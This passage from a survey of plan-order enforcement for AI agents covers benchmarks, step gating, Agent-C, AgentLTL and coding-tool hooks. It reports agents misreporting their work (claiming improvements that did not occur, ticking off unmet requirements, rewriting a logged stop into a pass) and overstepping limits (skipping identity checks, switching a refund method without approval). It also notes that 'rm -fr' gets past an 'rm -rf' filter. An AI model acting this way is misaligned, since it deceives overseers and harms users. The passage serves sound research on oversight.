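A premature write is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't catch every skipped step. An agent that lists a database's tables and then drops one without making a backup would not be counted as writing prematurely, because it read something first. MANTRA also checks only tool calls, so it can't verify that an agent asked for the user's confirmation in an ordinary message.

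### Perfect scores with broken procedures

Customer-service benchmarks have long scored an agent by whether the database ends up in the right state and the customer gets the right information. Two groups re-examined such runs to see how the agents reached their results.

In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) introduced AgentPex, which uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and judge whether the agent broke them. They applied it to 424 runs from the benchmark τ²-bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had a perfect score in 58 of its runs, and AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of those.

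That 83% sounds alarming, but the most common violation was trivial. The instructions told the agent not to write to the customer in the same message as a tool call, and Claude often did both. This made up 449 of the 723 recorded violations. The kinds that concern order or merging were much rarer:

- Claude skipped a verification step 30 times, usually a second look at the data after changing it.
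- GPT-4.1 put several tool calls in one turn 7 times, although the instructions allowed only one.
- o4-mini changed accounts 7 times without first confirming who the customer was.

The missing identity checks are the most serious of these, because checking identity first protects customers from impostors. The skipped verifications are harder to assess. In Sharma and colleagues' example, Claude cancelled two flights and didn't look them up afterwards. A plan that AgentPex had predicted for the task required it to do so, but the agent never saw that plan, so it can't have departed from it in the sense that matters for an approved plan.

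The instructions also required the agent to use a calculator tool, but in 11 cases it did the calculation itself. Sharma and colleagues suggest that it may have done this to save time or text. This is also a guess, since they didn't vary how much time or text using the tool took.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call a success corrupt if the agent reached the right result but broke the procedure. They ran three models on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and had GPT-5 judge each run on six points: whether the agent complied with company policy, described the policy correctly, did what it claimed to have done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions. Each point scores 0 or 1, and the gated score multiplies them all by the original result:

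gated success = success × s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × s₄ × s₅ × s₆

A single zero cancels the success.

| Tasks and model | Success | Gated success | Share of successes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Retail, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Retail, Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Airline, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 38% |
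| Airline, Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Cao and colleagues checked the judge by reviewing all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks by hand, and they confirmed 94–95% of them for each model. But few of the six points concern order. Many of the violations were false statements, such as a wrong refund amount or an invented rule about cancellations. The order-related ones, such as leaving out a required check, are counted in the policy compliance score, and the published results don't report them separately.

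One of the cases does resemble a departure from an approved plan. After seeing a summary, a customer agreed to a flight change with the refund going to a travel certificate. When the booking system rejected the certificate, Kimi-K2-Thinking switched to the customer's gift card without asking. The benchmark gave the run full marks because the gift card happened to be the expected answer. A score based on the final state couldn't have caught the unapproved switch.

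### What a direct test would need

No benchmark published by early December 2026 appears to test whether coding agents keep the order of a plan that a user has approved, though existing work contains parts of such a test. ANCHOR includes coding tasks with explicit order constraints, but these come from the developer's instructions rather than an approved plan. In *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), 16 developers revised and accepted 32 plans, and agents then carried them all out. The researchers checked whether the agents honoured the commitments that the developers had added, but not whether they kept the steps in order. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes related work, including a classification of six ways a harness can execute something other than what a person approved. It also mentions benchmarks that detect out-of-scope changes by comparing files before and after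 a run, but such a comparison can't show the order in which the changes were made.

A direct test would start with a plan that a real or simulated user has approved. Some runs should use the same plan without approval to show whether approval makes an agent more careful, which nobody knows yet. A simulated user would also have to answer at the checkpoints, or agents would lose points for waiting. Some of the answers should be late or refuse permission.

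The test's authors would then mark each pair of steps as free, as requiring the first step to finish, or as requiring the agent to know its result. The agent would see only the ordinary plan. With these marks, a scoring program could count departures and broken constraints separately, which none of the measures above does. In the database job, the two counts would often differ:

| What the agent does | Departs from the list? | Breaks a constraint? |
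|---|---|---|
| Updates the documentation first | Yes | No |
| Backs up and checks the backup in one command | Yes | No |
| Requests the check and puts the question to the user in the same turn, in that order | Not visibly | Yes |
| Backs up and drops the table in one command | Yes | Yes |
| Drops the table while waiting for the user's answer | Yes | Yes |

To catch the case in the third row, the scoring program would need to record when the agent received each result. Some of the backups should also be faulty, so that skipping the check has a consequence.

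To learn whether agents skip steps to save time, the test would have to vary how long one step takes. Restoring the backup might take a few seconds in some runs and an hour in others, with everything else the same. If agents skip this step more often when it takes an hour, that would be the first direct evidence for a motive that is so far only a guess.

Such a test would also need many runs. If an agent breaks a constraint in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that 100 runs will show no violation. A tester would need about 300 runs without a violation to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and even 1% is far too high if a violation means deleting a production database.

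## Releasing one step at a time

Users who can't rely on an agent to keep a plan in order can have software do it instead. In step gating, the next step stays unavailable until the current one is complete. Usually a server, a program separate from the agent, stores the plan and tracks the current step:

1. The agent asks for a step, and the server sends the instructions for that step only.
2. The agent carries it out.
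3. The agent sends back a record of what it did and what it found.
4. The server saves the record and releases the next step.

Cursor's staff advise splitting a plan where the agent should wait. Releasing one step at a time automates this, but makes every step a separate request. How well it protects the order depends on what the server accepts as proof that a step is complete, and on whether the agent could carry out a later step before the server releases it.

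### Checklists that the agent keeps itself

A simpler method is to have the agent keep its own checklist. In a January 2026 blog post, DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, describes how the coding agent Cline would announce that it was building both halves of an application, build one, and claim to have followed its plan. The lab recommends having the agent write the steps in a separate file. After each step, the agent must review and test its work and tick the step off before starting the next.

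The agent that does the work also ticks the boxes, although the post presents the checklist file as forcing it to finish each step. The post criticises two other tools because they "just add text" that an agent can disregard, but the same objection applies to the checklist file.

Such a checklist can still help. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, compared a self-kept list with several alternatives. A scripted user worked through a purchasing plan with the agent over 44 turns, asking for steps out of order, cancelling one and mentioning finished ones again. The agent succeeded only if it performed every available step exactly once when asked, performed no blocked or cancelled step, and repeated a step only on an explicit order. These are the success rates of one model, Qwen3-235B, on ten-step plans:

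| What the agent had besides the plan | Without reasoning each turn | With reasoning each turn |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% | 80% |
| An accurate checklist, shown every turn | 55% | 80% |
| A checklist it kept itself | 70% | not tested |
| An instruction each turn, such as "blocked" | 84% | 88% |
| The same instruction, and a gate that refused wrong steps | 98% | 95% |

The list the agent kept itself did better than the accurate checklist, perhaps because writing something down influences a model more than reading it. The agent still repeated finished steps more than 20 times in 128 conversations. Reasoning cut the gate's lead over the conversation alone from 60 points to 15, so a gate may add less with a stronger model. In a second set of tasks, about releasing software, the gate reached 93%, while the accurate checklist did no better than the conversation alone.

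*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* reports on nine real jobs, four of them software, in which Claude Code had to enforce its own rules. After each block of tasks, the main agent had to compare the files with an earlier inventory and stop if it found a change that no task had declared. It recorded such changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped because of them in only four. In another case, it logged a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script edited the wrong line, but the agent continued to the next block.

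Most of the 11 changes came from file-syncing software or from the users' own requests, so carrying on probably did little harm. But the rule was to stop, and nothing outside the agent enforced it. The paper also cites a study of agents working in loops, in which one loop ran for 67 rounds despite a limit of 30 that appeared only in the prompt.

### One procedure, given whole or in steps

The largest test of step gating used business procedures. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, ran 15,475 trials in 13 domains of SOP-Bench, which include classifying dangerous goods, admitting patients and detecting referral fraud. Four open-weight models received each procedure either whole, in the system prompt, or one step at a time from a server. The server released the next step when the model submitted a record of the current one.

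Each task has a set of expected tools, and the researchers measured how many of them the agent called:

coverage = expected tools called / all expected tools

A run counts as adherent if its coverage is at least 0.5. In the table, "same path" is the share of adherent runs that followed the most common sequence of tool calls. The last column is the share of all runs that were both adherent and correct. The figures cover 12 of the 13 domains because the researchers could not measure adherence reliably in the other one.

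| Model | Adherent, whole → steps | Same path, whole → steps | Change in all correct answers | Correct and adherent, whole → steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 53% → 58% | +2.3 points | 61.0% → 67.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 65% → 78% | −2.5 points | 78.6% → 79.0% |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 70% → 77% | −4.7 points | 84.8% → 82.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 74% → 79% | −3.8 points | 85.5% → 83.8% |

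Adherence rose for every model. Correct answers from runs that skipped most of the procedure fell from 2.1–4.5% of trials to 0.2–0.3%. Such answers had been much more common in one domain, vetting business customers. Kimi answered 71 of the 90 tasks correctly when given the whole procedure, but in 34 of those it had called fewer than half the expected tools. When given one step at a time, it answered 54 correctly, all in adherent runs.

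Step delivery cut DeepSeek's correct answers in that domain from 73 to 35, while correct answers from runs that followed the procedure went from 37 to 35. The shortcuts had often produced the right answer, and removing them did not improve the results of the full procedure. A company that must prove it made its checks, or a user about to delete a table, may accept that loss.

The smallest model, Ministral, gained 6.5 points in correct answers from adherent runs. About two-thirds of that gain came from answers it had previously reached by shortcuts. Its correct answers overall rose by 2.3 points, which could be due to chance. The three larger models each lost between 2.5 and 4.7 points in correct answers overall.

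### Adherence without order

Despite its name, the "adherence" measure behind these results doesn't account for the order of the calls, so a run with the right tools in the wrong order scores the same as a perfect one. It also doesn't measure whether the agent used the results of those calls. Suppose each step of the database job had its own tool. An agent that backed up the database (A), dropped the table (D) and updated the documentation (E) would have called three of the five tools, for a coverage of 0.6. It would count as adherent even though it hadn't checked the backup (B) or waited for the user's confirmation (C).

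The path measure takes order into account, but it compares runs with each other, not with the procedure, so a model that swapped the same two calls every time would score 100%. The gains on this measure were statistically clear only for DeepSeek and GLM, and Ministral's number of different paths rose by about half. Releasing the instructions in a fixed order therefore did not make the model's tool calls follow a fixed order.

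When Schabert and Peters measured adherence by whether agents called every expected tool, it was lower under step delivery for two models, falling from 87% to 84% for GLM and from 89% to 83% for Kimi. The drop may come partly from the measure, because SOP-Bench doesn't list the tools that each task requires. The researchers found that step delivery looks worse when the list is taken from successful whole-procedure runs and better when it is taken from successful step-by-step runs. The study is good evidence that gating keeps agents from abandoning most of a procedure, but it doesn't show whether gating keeps them from skipping a single step.

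The comparison also changed several things at once. Agents in the step-by-step runs saw shorter instructions, couldn't read ahead, and received extra guidance with each step, such as treating an empty tool result as success. That rule would be dangerous in a backup check, where an empty result may mean an empty backup. The researchers had also corrected the procedures using records from step-by-step pilot runs on the same tasks, which may have favoured the step-by-step runs.

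Clearer writing affected accuracy more than releasing steps one at a time did. In a preliminary comparison, DeepSeek answered 60.8% of tasks correctly with the original procedures. Rewriting them with explicit requirements, tool names, thresholds and exceptions raised this to 82.6%. Accuracy was 78.0% when the rewritten procedures were released one step at a time. The rewriting also made shortcuts easier, raising their share of correct answers from 0.3% to 5.1%, but releasing the steps one at a time reduced that share to 0.2%.

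### The cost of hiding later steps

An agent that sees only one step can't prepare for the next. Releasing one step at a time did worst on procedures that branch, where the next step depends on what the agent has found. In one of two domains on referral abuse, all four models lost 10 to 22 points in correct answers from runs that followed the procedure. The average loss in video classification was 21.6 points, but this may overstate the loss because the list of expected tools came from successful runs in which the agent saw the whole procedure. The researchers blame the agents' inability to see later steps, but they didn't test this by showing them those steps.

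The gains were largest where agents had been neglecting the procedure. In the domain of detecting falsified traffic, DeepSeek went from 9% to 68%. On patient intake, GLM went from 48% to 100%, but DeepSeek and Kimi did slightly worse.

Hiding a step could also do harm in the database job. An agent told only to "back up the database" doesn't know that the backup will soon hold the only copy of a table. It might store the file on a disk that someone clears every night. If it could see the whole plan, it would have a reason to be more careful.

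A gate can enforce the order of steps while letting the agent see the whole plan. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the agent had the full plan from the start, and the software only blocked steps that were not yet due. This might avoid some of the losses on branching procedures, but the two studies used different tasks, so their results can't be compared directly.

Step delivery also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much and took 2.2 to 2.8 times as long, because the harness sent the growing conversation to the model again at each step. A run with Kimi took 81 seconds instead of 37. The extra cost and time matter to a company processing thousands of cases, but hardly to someone about to delete data, since restoring a backup after a mistake may take an hour.

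### The database job behind a gate

Suppose a server releases the database job one step at a time and accepts the agent's report that a step is complete, except for step C, which only the user can complete, by clicking a button.

| What might go wrong | Does the gate prevent it? |
|---|---|
| The agent forgets B after the harness compacts the conversation | Yes, because the server still has B and sends it next |
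| The agent treats approval of the plan as the confirmation | Yes, if it waits for the server to release D |
| The agent drops the table before the server releases D | Only if it has no means of dropping tables until then |
| The agent reports B as complete without restoring the backup | No |
| The agent backs up and drops the table in one command during A | No |
| The plan names the wrong database | No |

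The gate also blocks four of the five safe orders, unless the server stores the dependencies between steps and can release E early.

A server that accepts the agent's word that a step is complete is stricter than a checklist the agent keeps itself, but it still depends on the agent's report being accurate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in which an agent claimed to have improved its work in all 54 cycles. Measurements showed no improvement or a decline in 56% of the cycles, but a gate that relied on the agent's own assessment accepted all 54.

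Moreira (2026), in *IACDM*, found the same weakness in a server that takes coding agents through eight phases. In early versions, the agent marked each requirement as met and the server checked the marks. Agents marked a document required in one phase as done, but almost none of the projects contained it. The server now checks that the file exists, and it accepts that tests have passed only if a separate process has confirmed it. It still can't assess the document's quality.

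A server can also run the check itself. *boost-pipeline*, by the developer sandermuller, does this for checks on code. If a check fails, the server returns the same step until the check passes. If the server has only the agent's report that a step is done, it records the step as "acknowledged" instead of "passed". A pass expires if the code later changes. In the database job, a similar rule would catch an agent that checked one backup and then overwrote it with another.

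Other systems offer parts of this. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes a gate that keeps any phase in which agents wrote files open until a security scan finds no problems. In Claude Code's experimental agent teams, Anthropic lets users attach a script that can block a task from being marked as completed. For step B, that script could restore the backup and compare the rows.

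A check can pass without testing anything, because some test programs report success when they find no tests to run. A gate can also block completed work. In 4 of 12 projects, Moreira's server failed to register tests that had passed. The agents got past it by submitting real test output to it, and they said so. An agent could have submitted invented output in the same way.

**Several actions inside one step.** The server controls which instructions the agent receives, but an agent with a command line and a database password can drop the table during any step. Withholding the deletion instruction also doesn't hide it from an agent that wrote the plan. A user could prevent early deletion by giving the agent a database account that can't delete tables, and having the server provide an account with that permission after C. The merged backup-and-delete command would then fail at the deletion.

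Even a gate that controls the actions has to check more than their order. Zhang and colleagues tested one with working tools and a smaller model. When the user asked for a step that was still blocked, the model sometimes carried out the missing earlier steps, which the user had not requested, and then the requested one. The gate allowed each call because the order was correct. A version that also refused unrequested steps raised success from 88% to 96%.

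Schabert and Peters excluded one domain, warehouse inspection, because its barcode tool gave the wrong answer in 62 of 150 cases. Working step by step, DeepSeek used the tool as instructed and got 45% of the cases right. When given the whole procedure, it got 57% right because it took a shortcut, ignoring the instruction to use the faulty tool and reading the answer from the input data instead.

The records of each step made such faults easier to find. In pilot runs of a customer-service procedure, they showed that agents were considering whether to escalate a case before checking whether it was already resolved. Another agent corrected the order within a minute, and the accuracy lost by delivering steps one at a time fell from 14 points to 4. In the database job, the user would have to find a mistake like that before step D, because the records can't be used to restore the table.

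### From business procedures to code

The business results probably carry over best to coding jobs that resemble a business procedure, with a fixed sequence and few decisions, such as the database job. Even for these jobs, the tests differ from coding. SOP-Bench gives the agent named tools that return stored results, so a call usually corresponds to one part of one step. A coding agent's shell command can do several steps at once, and its effects are real. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can check the separate commands on one line before it runs them. But a line that runs a script shows only the script's name.

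Bug fixing is a poorer match, because it often takes several rounds of editing and testing. A server that only moves forward would have to treat all those rounds as one step, and the gate couldn't control the order of work within them. If the server gated every edit, the agent would have to keep asking to go back. The losses on branching procedures suggest that gating could also hurt bug fixing, because each test result changes what the agent should do next.

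Direct evidence from coding is limited. The executors that took agents through a declared plan helped the weakest model most on coding tasks, which fits Ministral's gain. Moreira also reports that one version of the phase system lost most of its enforcement because the host software couldn't support it. The model then generated a statement that it had met the requirements, which the system had no way to check. Moreira withdrew that version but calls the incident a single uncontrolled observation.

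In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, each task went to a new subagent that saw only that task and the files it could change. The subagents left one undeclared change in the project's files, but the paper did not compare them with agents that saw the whole plan. The narrow view also delayed action on a known fault. In four tasks, a subagent noted that a book chapter never referred to two of its figures. Its instructions were to record such problems without fixing them, and nobody acted until the authors noticed the fault while reading the chapter.

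## Checking order rules before each action

A gate that releases one step at a time also holds back steps that could safely run at any time. A looser method lets the agent choose its next action and intervenes only where order matters. Someone writes each order constraint as a rule that a program can test, and the harness records what the agent has done. Before an action runs, the program checks it against the rules and the record. If the action would break a rule, the harness blocks it and the agent has to choose another.

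In the database job, a rule checker would block the agent from dropping the table (D) until the record contained the user's confirmation (C), but it would never block the documentation update (E).

Two research systems, Agent-C and AgentLTL, work this way. Their tests used customer service and arithmetic, not coding.

### A "before" rule

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, which enforces rules on agents that act through named tools. For each call, its record holds the tool, the inputs, the result and some facts about the state of the system just before the call. The rule that matters most for plans has the form before(P, condition 1, Q, condition 2), which means:

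for every call of P that meets condition 1, there is an earlier call of Q that meets condition 2

In one example, a shop's agent may look up an order (P) only if it has already looked up the customer by email (Q). Condition 2 requires that the email search found a user, that this user owns the order, and that the order exists. If the identity check fails, the agent can't see the order. This handles the stricter kind of order constraint, which depends on the earlier step's result as well as its completion. The program tests the result, so the rule holds even if the model never reads that result.

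A "before" rule applies only if the agent calls P. Agent-C also has a sequence rule, which requires both calls to happen. The "before" rule is better for a deletion because an agent that finds a bad backup should be able to stop without dropping the table. A sequence rule would count stopping as a violation.

### Finding a permitted action

When the model writes a tool call, Agent-C provisionally adds it to the record. It then translates the record and the rules into logical formulas and uses a solver called Z3 to check whether the formulas can all be true together. If they can, Agent-C allows the call.

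The record lists the calls already made and doesn't restrict later ones. Suppose the agent proposes D when the record contains only the backup (A). No later call can put a confirmation before D, so the formulas contradict each other and Agent-C discards the call. If the agent proposes E instead, the formulas are consistent and the call runs.

Agent-C then has the model generate another call. With open-weight models, Agent-C has access to the probability of each possible next token, so it deletes the rejected part and samples again, with a penalty against repeating the same violation. Commercial providers don't reveal all these probabilities, so for Claude and GPT-5, Agent-C discards the whole call and prompts the model again. If the model runs out of attempts, Agent-C inserts a harmless call that records an error message, which the model receives the next time it chooses an action.

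Going back a few tokens works better than prompting again. On retail tasks with the small model Qwen3-8B, it had a success rate of 42.1%, compared with 36.5% for prompting again, and discarded far less text. The agents followed the rules in every run with either method.

### Results in customer service

Kamath and colleagues used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. They added 17 hostile tasks to each set. In these tasks, a simulated user tries to get the agent to break company policy. Conformance, the share of runs in which the agent broke no rule, rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5.

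Those starting figures combine the ordinary and hostile tasks. The table shows the ordinary ones alone.

| Model and tasks | Conformance, without → with Agent-C | Task success, without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

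Without Agent-C, Claude followed the rules in only 23.5% of runs on the hostile retail tasks. A shop with mostly honest customers would therefore see a smaller gain from Agent-C than the combined figure. Some of the rules also have nothing to do with order, such as the one requiring refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card.

Agent-C refuses every call that breaks a written rule, so 100% conformance is expected if the checker works. The 1.5 to 4.8 point rise in task success is more informative, because refusals could have left agents stuck. A run counted as successful only if it also followed the rules, so some of the gain may come from runs that previously reached the right result by breaking a rule.

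Weaker models gained more from Agent-C. On ordinary retail tasks, it raised Qwen3-8B's conformance from 23.5% to 100% and its success rate from 11.3% to 42.1%. With DynaGuard, in which a second model judges each action against a policy in plain English, the same model reached 69.2% conformance and 7.2% success. With AgentSpec, an earlier rule system, it reached 85.8% conformance and 29.4% success. On the airline tasks, AgentSpec had a slightly higher success rate than Agent-C with the larger Qwen3-32B.

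The checking takes time. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 seconds without it.

### The database plan as rules

Suppose each step of the database job has its own tool. Three rules cover the whole chain from the backup (A) and its check (B) to the deletion (D). They are written here in a simplified form of Agent-C's notation, without condition 1 because they apply to every call:

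```
before(check_backup(file=f), back_up(),            result is f)
before(ask_user(file=f),     check_backup(file=f), result is "rows match")
before(drop_table(file=f),   ask_user(file=f),     result is "yes")
```

f is the name of the backup file. The tool that drops the table must specify the backup it relies on by name, and the rules require the same file throughout.

| Already in the record | Proposed action | Decision |
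|---|---|---|
| Nothing | E: update the documentation | Allowed |
| A | D: drop the table | Refused, because the user hasn't confirmed |
| A, then B with rows missing | C: ask the user to confirm | Refused, because the check failed |
| A, then B with matching rows | E: update the documentation | Allowed |
| A and B, then a second backup | C, naming the second backup | Refused, because nobody has checked that file |
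| A, B and C, with the answer "yes" | D: drop the table | Allowed |

E appears in no rule, so the agent can do it at any point. The rules therefore allow all five safe orders and none of the other 115. If the new documentation describes the table as gone, one more rule can require the agent to do D before E.

Liu and colleagues' order score would miss the unchecked second backup. The rules catch it, but only if every backup gets a new name. If the agent overwrites the first file, the old check still appears to cover the new backup. Comparing the two backups' fingerprints, short codes computed from each file's contents, would solve this.

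In the τ-bench tests, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool called `action_confirmed`, which only records the user's approval. The agent could mistakenly call this tool without approval, and the solver would accept the record. For a deletion, it would be safer if the harness recorded the approval itself after the user clicked a button.

### Scoring order with AgentLTL

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use one set of rules to score finished runs, block calls and train a model. The rules are in a form of linear temporal logic, a standard notation for what must happen before, after or until something else. Each rule has a weight, and the score is:

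compliance = 1 − (total weight of broken rules / total weight of all rules)

The rules fall into six layers. The last column gives the lowest and highest pass rates among seven models when nothing enforced the rules.

| Layer | What the rules check | Weight per rule | Pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Branching | The agent takes the right branch and avoids the wrong one | 2 | 65–100% |
| 2. Arguments from the prompt | Inputs match the values given in the task | 1.5 | 74–100% |
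| 3. Global order | All the required calls occur in the full sequence | 4 | 11–69% |
| 4. Pairwise order | One particular call comes before another | 3 | 14–81% |
| 5. Call counts | Each tool runs the right number of times | 3 | 86–98% |
| 6. Exact arguments | All inputs are right, including computed ones | 1 | 68–100% |

One task in the paper has rules with a total weight of 46.5. A run that broke only the task's global order rule would lose 4 / 46.5, or about 0.09, and still score 0.91. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent followed the required order, even though order rules carry the largest weights.

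The tasks come from twelve templates, each a fixed procedure with adjustable numbers. Two are simple loops or series of choices, three process every item in a list, one has a loop inside another, one repeatedly branches on a tool's result, and five combine these patterns. In one list template, the agent sends the even numbers to one tool and the odd numbers to another, then adds up the results with a third. The tools do simple arithmetic and mostly have uninformative names like `tool_a`, so that a model can't guess the procedure from them. A correct run takes 2 to 50 tool calls.

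All seven models scored lowest on global order, the strictest layer, where a single missing call breaks the whole sequence. But they scored next lowest on pairwise order, and their call counts were mostly right, so missing calls can't explain most of the failures. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 15% of its global order checks and still gave the correct answer in 94% of runs.

This differs from earlier studies of bug-fixing plans and written manuals, where agents left out steps much more often than they reordered them. The difference may be partly because the AgentLTL tasks list every call in long loops. Elkoussy and Perez saw models sometimes batch sequential calls into parallel steps, and suggest that models take shortcuts when following the procedure takes too much work. They didn't vary the amount of work, so this explanation remains a guess here too.

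### Warning the agent or ending the run

The researchers tried two ways of enforcing the rules. In block-and-warn, the harness refuses the call and tells the agent which rule it would break. If the agent immediately repeats exactly the same call, the harness treats this as a deliberate override and runs it. In soft-block, the harness refuses the call and ends the run after three violations of the same rule. Each model made 360 runs in each setting.

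| Model | Compliance: no enforcement | Block-and-warn | Soft-block | Correct answers: no enforcement | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
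| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |

Block-and-warn raised compliance for all but the two of the seven models that had complied best without it. Correct answers rose by 1.9 points on average, but only because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash made large gains. The other five models gave fewer correct answers. Agent-C's tests showed no such loss with Claude and GPT-5, but the reason is hard to identify because the tasks and retry methods were so different.

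Soft-block produced lower compliance than block-and-warn for six models. For three, it was worse than no enforcement (according to the paper's text, it was the worst setting for four, but the table shows three). It also reduced correct answers for every model. An agent whose run has ended can't recover from its mistake, and the calls it never made count as failures.

Ending the run may still be the better outcome for the database job, despite the low score, because it leaves the table in place. But Elkoussy and Perez warn that ending a procedure partway through can leave a system in an inconsistent state, and they tested enforcement only with tools that had no lasting effects.

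Block-and-warn lets an agent override a refusal by repeating the blocked call, which would be a poor choice for deletions. Agents did this in only 680 of 62,811 refusals about global order, or about 1%. That rate is low for ordinary mistakes, but an agent shouldn't be able to override a rule protecting the only copy of a table by repeating the call.

### Training on the rules

The AgentLTL score falls when calls come in the wrong sequence, so it can be used directly as a reward for keeping an order. Elkoussy and Perez used it to train a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 300 short tasks. Compliance made up half the reward, and the correctness of the answer and the similarity of the calls to a reference run made up a quarter each.

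The main test used 39 tasks from two patterns that the researchers had kept out of the training data: a loop that stops at a target and a series of choices between tools. Correct answers rose from 3 tasks (7.7%) to 18 (46.2%), and average compliance rose from 0.628 to 0.803. In a separate test with familiar patterns but new tool names, correct answers rose by about as much as in the main test, which suggests the model had learned more than a list of names.

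After training, the model did worse on one pattern with a loop inside another, falling from 6 correct answers out of 7 to 1. The researchers think the original model had been getting these right without properly carrying out the loop. They trained only one model and report no comparison with a model trained without the compliance score, so it is unclear how much of the overall improvement came from rewarding compliance.

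### Hooks in current coding tools

Users of coding agents can already run a check before each action with hooks, which are scripts or other handlers that the harness runs at fixed points. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* describes them as a way to ensure that certain actions always happen, without relying on the model to choose them.

In Claude Code, a `PreToolUse` hook runs after the model has written a tool call and before the harness carries it out. It receives the name of the tool and its inputs. It can deny the call or send it to the user for a decision, among other options. Anthropic gives an example that blocks a dangerous way of deleting files:

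1. The model requests the command `rm -rf /tmp/build`.
2. The harness sees that it is a shell command starting with `rm` and runs the user's script.
3. The script finds the text `rm -rf` in the command and returns "deny".
4. The harness blocks the command and gives the model the reason.

The script looks for a particular piece of text. The command `rm -fr` does the same thing and would get past it.

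Hooks have some strengths for enforcing order. A hook's denial holds even in the mode that bypasses permission prompts, according to *Claude Code Hooks Explained*. Hooks in the user's settings also run when a subagent calls a tool, so the rule would still apply to a subagent that was never told to wait.

But the example checks one command at a time, and an order rule also needs a record of earlier steps. For the database job, the user could write one hook that runs after each tool call and logs a successful backup check, and another that blocks any command to drop a table unless the log contains the check and the confirmation. The log would have to be stored where the agent couldn't edit it. Claude Code can also pass the text of an approved plan to a hook, so a developer could build a tool that turns the plan into rules as soon as the user approves it.

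By default, Claude Code usually carries out an action even if the hook's script crashes, times out or has a mistyped path. A script that ends with exit code 1, the usual sign of failure, doesn't block the action either, though code 2 does. Setting `onFailure: "block"` makes these failures stop the action. Anthropic warns that the filter deciding which shell commands trigger a hook is "best-effort", and recommends permission rules for a hard block. However, a deny rule would still block D after the user had confirmed.

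Codex has similar hooks. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, they can block shell commands, file edits and calls to outside tools connected through MCP, a standard for linking agents to other software. The document describes them as "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary" because Codex can often do the same work another way, and some shell calls don't trigger the hook.

At a checkpoint, a Codex hook can't send a call to the user for a decision. If it tries, Codex reports an error and continues with the call, so a hook written to ask the user before D would let the agent drop the table. This may have changed, because OpenAI's page may be out of date. It lists asynchronous hooks as unsupported, but *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0* (2026) covers their arrival in a later version. It's safer to test such a hook on something harmless before relying on it.

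### Rules that nobody wrote

A checker enforces only the rules it has, so it can't protect a check or a confirmation that the user forgot to include.

Models can help write the rules. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn the retail policy into rules, then ran Qwen3-8B with them. Conformance and task success were the same as with rules written by people. But that policy already stated what had to come first. With a numbered plan, the model would have to guess which steps depend on which. The user could check three short rules before approving the plan, which may be easier than watching the whole run, though neither study tested this.

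Rules can also miss changes made by other people. Agent-C assumes that nothing else alters the system while the agent works. If a colleague's program adds a row to the old table after the backup, the record still shows a successful check, and D would delete a row that has no copy. A rule that compares the table with the backup again just before D would reduce this risk.

### Steps that must happen eventually

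Some rules, such as "after dropping the table, update the documentation", can't be enforced partway through a run. The agent could still update the documentation later, so it hasn't definitely broken the rule until the run ends. AgentLTL checks such rules only after the run is over. Agent-C checks them when the agent tries to finish, and if a required call is missing, the run ends in an error state and the call is never made.

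A deadline solves part of the problem. If E must come within three calls of D, the harness can detect a violation after the third call, though it can't undo those calls. In Claude Code, a hook can also run when the agent is about to finish and send it back to work, which helps if the agent forgot a final step.

This limit matters because agents often leave steps out. A "before" rule catches a missing step only if a later step depends on it. If the agent skips B, the harness will block C and D, but it won't catch a skipped E because no later step depends on E.

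### Commands that hide what they do

Both research systems used named tools with clear inputs, so the checker could determine what each call would do, which is harder with shell commands.

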